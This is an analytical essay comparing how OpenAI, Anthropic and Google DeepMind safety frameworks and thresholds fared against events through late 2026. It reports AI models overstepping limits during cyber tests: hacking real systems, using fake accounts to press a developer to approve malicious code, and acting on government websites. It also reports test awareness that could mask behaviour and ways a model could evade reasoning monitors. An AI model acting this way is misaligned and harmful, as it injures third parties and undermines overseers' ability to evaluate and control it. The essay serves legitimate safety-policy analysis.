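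Critical ratings are now normal for OpenAI's products. On 17 November it launched two more models rated Critical in cybersecurity, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that the new Astra had also reached High in self-improvement. Under the 2025 framework, a model is High in that category if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant.

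At the Critical level for self-improvement, OpenAI must also halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards, and the 2025 text doesn't specify them here either. One sign of that level is that, for several months, AI has cut the time needed to produce a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024. A company that waited for this sign would have built several generations of models before it had to stop. The framework's other sign, an AI research scientist better than any human, would come earlier, but OpenAI would need the safeguards ready by then.

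## Anthropic's safety levels and Google DeepMind's capability levels against events

OpenAI had not written its strictest safeguards when it first needed them, and Anthropic had deliberately left a similar gap in its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. The policy, the first of its kind, was a set of if-then commitments built on *AI Safety Levels* (ASLs), each a package of safeguards for models of a given ability. Level 2 covered the models of the time, and level 3 was for models that could, for example, give real help to someone making a biological weapon. Anthropic (2026), in a post introducing the policy's third version, explains that it had described these two levels in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined because safeguards were hard to specify for models several generations away.

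If a model became too dangerous for its existing safeguards, Anthropic would stop training or releasing it until the safeguards were adequate. The company hoped that the prospect of a pause would push its staff to build safeguards in time, and that rivals would adopt similar policies. It expected some later safeguards to be too hard for one company, but hoped that by then governments would have seen the danger and would help.

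### The threshold for autonomy

One of the 2023 triggers for level 3 was a model's ability to do much of what it would need to copy itself and keep running without human help. The threshold was a success rate above 50% on such tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours.

People disagreed about which set of tasks the percentage referred to. The policy's appendix listed five tasks. In the discussion under the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critic accused Anthropic of treating these five as an early warning when they were the threshold itself. An Anthropic employee and another reader replied that the threshold applied to a wider class of tasks, of which the five were a sample, and the critic withdrew the accusation. The distinction matters because five tasks are a small sample. A model that could do exactly half of the wider class would pass two or fewer of the five half the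 time, and so could easily look safer than it was.

In October 2024 Anthropic rewrote the policy and turned this threshold into a *checkpoint*. A model that reached it would get more testing, and Anthropic would speed up its work on stronger safeguards, but level 3 would no longer apply automatically. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and later decided that models with these abilities did not need level 3. This is weaker evidence that a requirement was unneeded than in the recombinant DNA case, because it is Anthropic's judgement of its own requirement, with no experiment reported.

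The rewrite made the policy less specific in other ways. Anthropic replaced tests chosen in advance with a requirement to argue that each model was far enough from the thresholds. It also extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequency over quality. The 2023 policy had covered *containment*, which includes stopping a model from escaping on its own, but the forum post pointed out that the new text covered only security against theft.

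In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic still promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place. But the chief executive and one other officer would decide whether the safeguards were adequate. According to the forum post, this arrangement failed the "LeCun test", named after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe. A policy passes if it would keep a company safe even with someone that sceptical in charge.

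One commenter who shared this objection later dropped it. The commenter reasoned that promising particular safeguards would waste effort because nobody yet knew which would matter most, and that a general promise was better as long as outsiders audited it. Anthropic had made a general promise, but no auditor could overrule the company.

### Level 3 and the biology tests

Anthropic activated level 3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, although it had not established that the model could help a novice make a weapon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in the version then in force, required the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show otherwise.

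The most important new safeguards were *classifiers*, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block a narrow class of dangerous information. To protect the model's weights, Anthropic limited how fast data could leave its systems and required two people to authorise some actions.

In 2026, Anthropic concluded that level 3 was feasible at a reasonable cost and that having to meet it had led the company to build better classifiers. This is the best evidence among the AI cases that a threshold written in advance can lead a company to build a safeguard. However, the evidence comes from the company that wrote the threshold, and there is no way to know what Anthropic would have built without one.

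Two details weaken the record. Earlier in May 2025, Anthropic had narrowed the level 3 security standard so that it no longer required protecting weights against sophisticated insiders. Its reason was sensible, since the main fear was that many users would get around the safeguards, not that an employee would steal the model. But Anthropic relaxed the promise in the same month it came due. In August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about that report, the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier.

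The threshold was much harder to apply than the safeguards were to build. Anthropic found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. In biology, for example, its models now pass most of the tests that staff can run quickly, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 20% chance that a model could really help a novice. A model that could help would pass a quick quiz 99% of the time, but harmless models now know enough to pass 90% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops from 20% to about 2%. If it passes, the chance rises only to about 22%. The quiz was useful while models failed it, but Anthropic learns almost nothing from it now that they pass.

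Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. Suspecting that a model had crossed one was enough for Anthropic to protect its own models, but it was a weak argument for others to do the same.

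### The 2026 rewrite

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced most of the policy. It gave three reasons: ambiguous thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards at the higher levels that a single company might be unable to build. As an example of the third, it cited a RAND report on protecting model weights. RAND considers its highest security level, which is meant to stop the most capable state attackers, "currently not possible".

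Anthropic could have defined level 4 loosely enough to meet it easily, but thought this would defeat the purpose. Instead, it separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do.

| Ability | Anthropic's promise in May 2025 | Anthropic's own plan in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons | Level 3 | At least the level 3 protections |
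| Helping expert teams make much worse weapons | Level 4, with details to follow | Level 3 protections for more kinds of use |
| Doing the job of a junior AI researcher | Level 3 security, and a written case that the risk from misaligned models is acceptable | No separate threshold |
| Dramatically speeding up AI progress | At least level 4 security | Ambitious security research, and AI-checked logs of all critical development work |
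| Carrying out sophisticated cyberattacks | Continuing study, with no threshold | Not covered |

The stronger measures, such as security against attacks by states, are now mainly recommendations for the industry. Anthropic also required itself to publish two kinds of document. A *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists goals that the company will grade itself on but does not promise to reach. A *risk report*, due every three to six months, must assess the overall danger from its models and disclose any important lapse in its safeguards.

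The biggest loss was the promise to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, thought dropping it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A company that breaks a promise to pause will face public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, but one that publishes a report admitting a high risk and carries on will attract much less attention. They also worried that rivals would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

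According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's answer is that safety depends on what every developer does. If Anthropic stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic could no longer do useful safety research. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could force an expensive halt. Karnofsky, whose 2024 papers argued for if-then commitments, led the work on the new version.

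Williams and Freund came to accept much of this. The old promise had never been firm, since a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They doubted that Anthropic would have paused, and would rather it be honest about that than make a promise it would not keep. They still thought Anthropic could have made more promises of its own, such as requiring the board to approve the release of very capable models.

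The point about incentives is the strongest part of Anthropic's case, but it is also an argument against any threshold that costs money to cross, including those in the new policy. An outside body with the power to declare a threshold crossed would reduce the problem without removing the pause. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might pause in other cases. The July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* states that Anthropic "would strongly consider" doing so, but no one could show that a company had broken that commitment.

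### Measuring a doubling

The threshold for speeding up AI progress shows how hard it is to define an ability nobody has seen. In 2024 Anthropic set it at the point where a single year would bring two years' worth of progress at the average rate of 2018 to 2024. It estimated that rate by multiplying the yearly growth in training compute, in the efficiency of algorithms and in the value of improvements made after training:

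4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35

Two years of progress in one would therefore be 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute.

*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* found several problems with this figure. Nobody can observe effective compute directly, so developers must infer it from test scores. By the time a company has seen a thousandfold increase, it will already be moving faster than that. AI research can speed up the second and third factors, but it can't increase the supply of chips in the short run. If compute keeps growing 4.2-fold a year, the other two factors would have to grow about 290-fold in a year to reach the figure, instead of their usual 8.4-fold. That is equivalent to 2.7 years of their normal progress.

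Anthropic revised this part of the policy in March 2025, February 2026, April 2026 and July 2026. The July revision addressed whether the threshold would be met if AI's help only kept AI progress at its usual pace when it would otherwise have slowed down. Anthropic decided that it would not, because the threshold is meant to catch AI improving itself faster and faster. The company acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

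The following month, it said in the public version of its risk report that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two but described a figure above two as plausible. METR used numbers from the private version to calculate that one important indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

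In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The same week, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that Anthropic had crossed the full threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, cited METR's findings that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI was probably most of the reason the pace had lasted.

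The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range for the speed-up as about 1.3 to 3. A speed-up of exactly 2 is therefore a poor trigger for a duty. A duty that begins when 2 is within the plausible range would have applied months earlier.

Outsiders can't settle the question either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because publishing it might help other developers. Measurement is also getting worse as it becomes more important. Anthropic's best tests of research ability no longer distinguish between its strongest models, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,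 2026) reports the same problem with METR's own tests of public models.

### Safety cases, imagined and written

Anthropic researchers had also tried to imagine the evidence a developer would need to show that a future model was safe, rather than the safeguards it would need. *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, published in 2024, assumed a model that might be able to copy itself or cause a catastrophe through cyberattacks or biological weapons. It sketched how a developer could argue that such a model would not sabotage the people using it.

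One sketch would use *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of what a model's internal computations do, to look for signs that the model was plotting something. Another would examine what training had rewarded, to show that the model had no incentive to learn sabotage. The third relied on safeguards outside the model. The researchers said all three were hypothetical examples, not company policy, and admitted that none fully dealt with the risk.

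The sketches do not use the easiest argument, which is that the model is too weak to do serious harm. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) lists this kind of argument first of four. It requires no knowledge of a model's motives, but it stops working once models are capable of serious harm, and the sketches were written for such models.

Anthropic practised on existing models in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which rated the risk of sabotage as very low but not negligible. By August 2026 the company had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that rating with eight main claims. Parts of the argument resemble the sketches, such as the claim that the training its models received was unlikely to have made them dangerous. But the first claim is that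 the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide, and several others rest on experience with earlier models. According to the report, the argument could be wrong if hidden abilities are stronger than staff believe or appear suddenly as models grow.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion that October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not sure that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Unpublished examples also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

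So two years after the sketches, the case for safety still depended largely on the models' limited capabilities, an argument that, according to the sketches, would stop working. Having the sketches did not mean that Anthropic could carry them out, but they were still useful because they identified in advance which evidence was missing.

The review was limited. METR saw only the internal risk report and described its work as relatively lightweight, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to the company, and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR's conclusions were less favourable than Anthropic's, which counts against the idea that it simply approves whatever it is shown. The objection about authority is harder to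 answer, because METR (2026) had found in May that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and the policy did not oblige Anthropic to change course in response.

The duty to disclose lapses has worked better than one might expect from a company reporting on itself. Besides the gap in the classifiers, the August report described agents that had run unmonitored with access to sensitive resources, and a model that had been trained directly on misaligned behaviour. Mowshowitz discusses these and several other disclosures in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

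### Claude on real systems

In July 2026, nine days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic announced that its own models had broken into real systems during tests of their hacking ability. A misunderstanding with a company that built the tests had left the environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Claude had instructions stating that it was in a simulation with no internet access.

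Anthropic found three such incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while preparing files for METR, staff found that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) dates the fourth incident to January, so nobody noticed it for about seven months. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

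In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left internet access on, as was then its practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published in October, reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one of these runs, in which the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

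Also in October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had acted without permission on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Anthropic then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Anthropic's levels covered what criminals might do with a released model and what thieves might do with a stolen one, but not the harm that occurred, which came from tests meant to make the company safer. Anthropic had dropped the word "containment" from its policy in 2024. It had listed hacking as an ability to study, without setting a threshold, and dropped it in 2026. A threshold alone would probably not have been enough, since OpenAI had one and its models also got out.

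A simple rule could have prevented the four incidents in the misconfigured environment. For example, the rule could have required staff to try to reach an outside website from the test machine before every dangerous test, and to cancel the test if they succeeded. Such a rule would not have helped at AISI, where internet access was intentional, though AISI no longer leaves it on by default. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a safeguard for both situations, which Anthropic built after the incidents. A classifier watches for escape attempts and unexpected internet access, and when it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

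### When a model suspects a test

Newer Claude models did better when researchers replayed the AISI scenario. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason. Better training may have improved the models' behaviour, or the models may have recognised that they were being evaluated. Such *test awareness* undermines any threshold or safety case that depends on good behaviour in tests, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will look safer during testing than it is otherwise.

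In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases. This doesn't prove that the model behaved well because it suspected a test. One way to investigate is to change how real a situation looks. When Anthropic edited a transcript from one of the earlier incidents to make it clearer that the target was not a simulation, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked. For that model, at least, believing that the target was simulated did not fully explain the attack.

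Researchers often learn that a model is treating a task as a possible test by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also relies on this reasoning for part of its safety policy. Its Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, defines *critical capability levels*, at which a model could cause severe harm without added safeguards. Like the other companies' policies, it covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. Google DeepMind tests models regularly and tries to set off an alert before one reaches a critical level.

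In February 2025 Google DeepMind added a plan for models that might deceive their developers. Once a model can reason well enough about its own situation to undermine human control, an automated monitor should check its written reasoning for signs that it is doing so. The plan holds until the model can reason effectively in ways the monitor cannot follow. Beyond that level, the company said that further safeguards might be necessary and that research on them was continuing, so it too had not specified the safeguards for its last level.

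This requirement is unusually transparent because it includes the condition under which it will stop working. That condition is hard to detect, since a monitor that finds only harmless reasoning may be watching a harmless model or one that doesn't write down its plans. Testers therefore need separate evidence. For example, they can ask a model to solve hard problems without writing anything down, or to evade the monitor on purpose, as testers asked OpenAI's Astra to do.

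Developers can also make the evidence unreliable. If they grade a model's written reasoning during training, the model may learn to write what graders like. Mowshowitz lists lapses from Anthropic's August report, including that the company had exposed its models' reasoning to a good deal of this training pressure.

### The delay in November

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

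The threshold for accelerating AI research could have prompted it, because Anthropic had told investors a few weeks earlier that it might soon meet that threshold. But under the current policy, meeting the threshold does not by itself require a delay. Anthropic must delay only if it has or is about to have a model that meets the threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will, or if every competitor with such a model can show that its own risks are contained and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Neither condition seems to describe November 2026, when OpenAI was close behind or ahead and was still working out its own safety standards.

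So the delay looks like a decision by Anthropic's leadership, of the kind the company had said it "would strongly consider". The May 2025 policy might have forced a similar decision, because it required security against state attackers for a model that dramatically sped up AI progress, and restrictions on further training if that security was not ready. Nine months after removing that duty as unrealistic for a single company, Anthropic chose on its own to pause and work on security. Six weeks is a much smaller burden than an open-ended halt, but the episode weakens the argument that no company can realistically slow down alone.

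| Requirement | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3 safeguards against weapons made by novices | In force since May 2025, with a long gap in the classifiers; no public case tests the need | Workable, but too early to judge |
| Level 3 safeguards for models that pass the autonomy tasks | Anthropic withdrew the trigger in October 2024 | Unneeded, in Anthropic's judgement |
| Level 4 safeguards | Never fully defined, and mostly turned into advice for the industry | Unworkable for one company, according to Anthropic |
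| Safeguards triggered by a doubling of AI progress | Four revisions, and no agreement on whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold | Unworkable so far |
| Disclosing lapses in safeguards | In force since February 2026; the August report disclosed several | Right |
| Checking that dangerous tests are cut off from the internet | No specific duty in the safety levels | Missed |
| Google DeepMind's monitoring of written reasoning | Still usable, but models are getting harder to monitor | Too early to judge |

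The verdict on level 4 is the most disputable. RAND's statement was about its top security level. Anthropic's level 4 corresponded roughly to RAND's second-highest level, which nobody has shown to be impossible to reach. Anthropic might have reached it by 2026 if it had written the standard in 2023 and started building then. If so, "right but not acted on" would be a fairer verdict.
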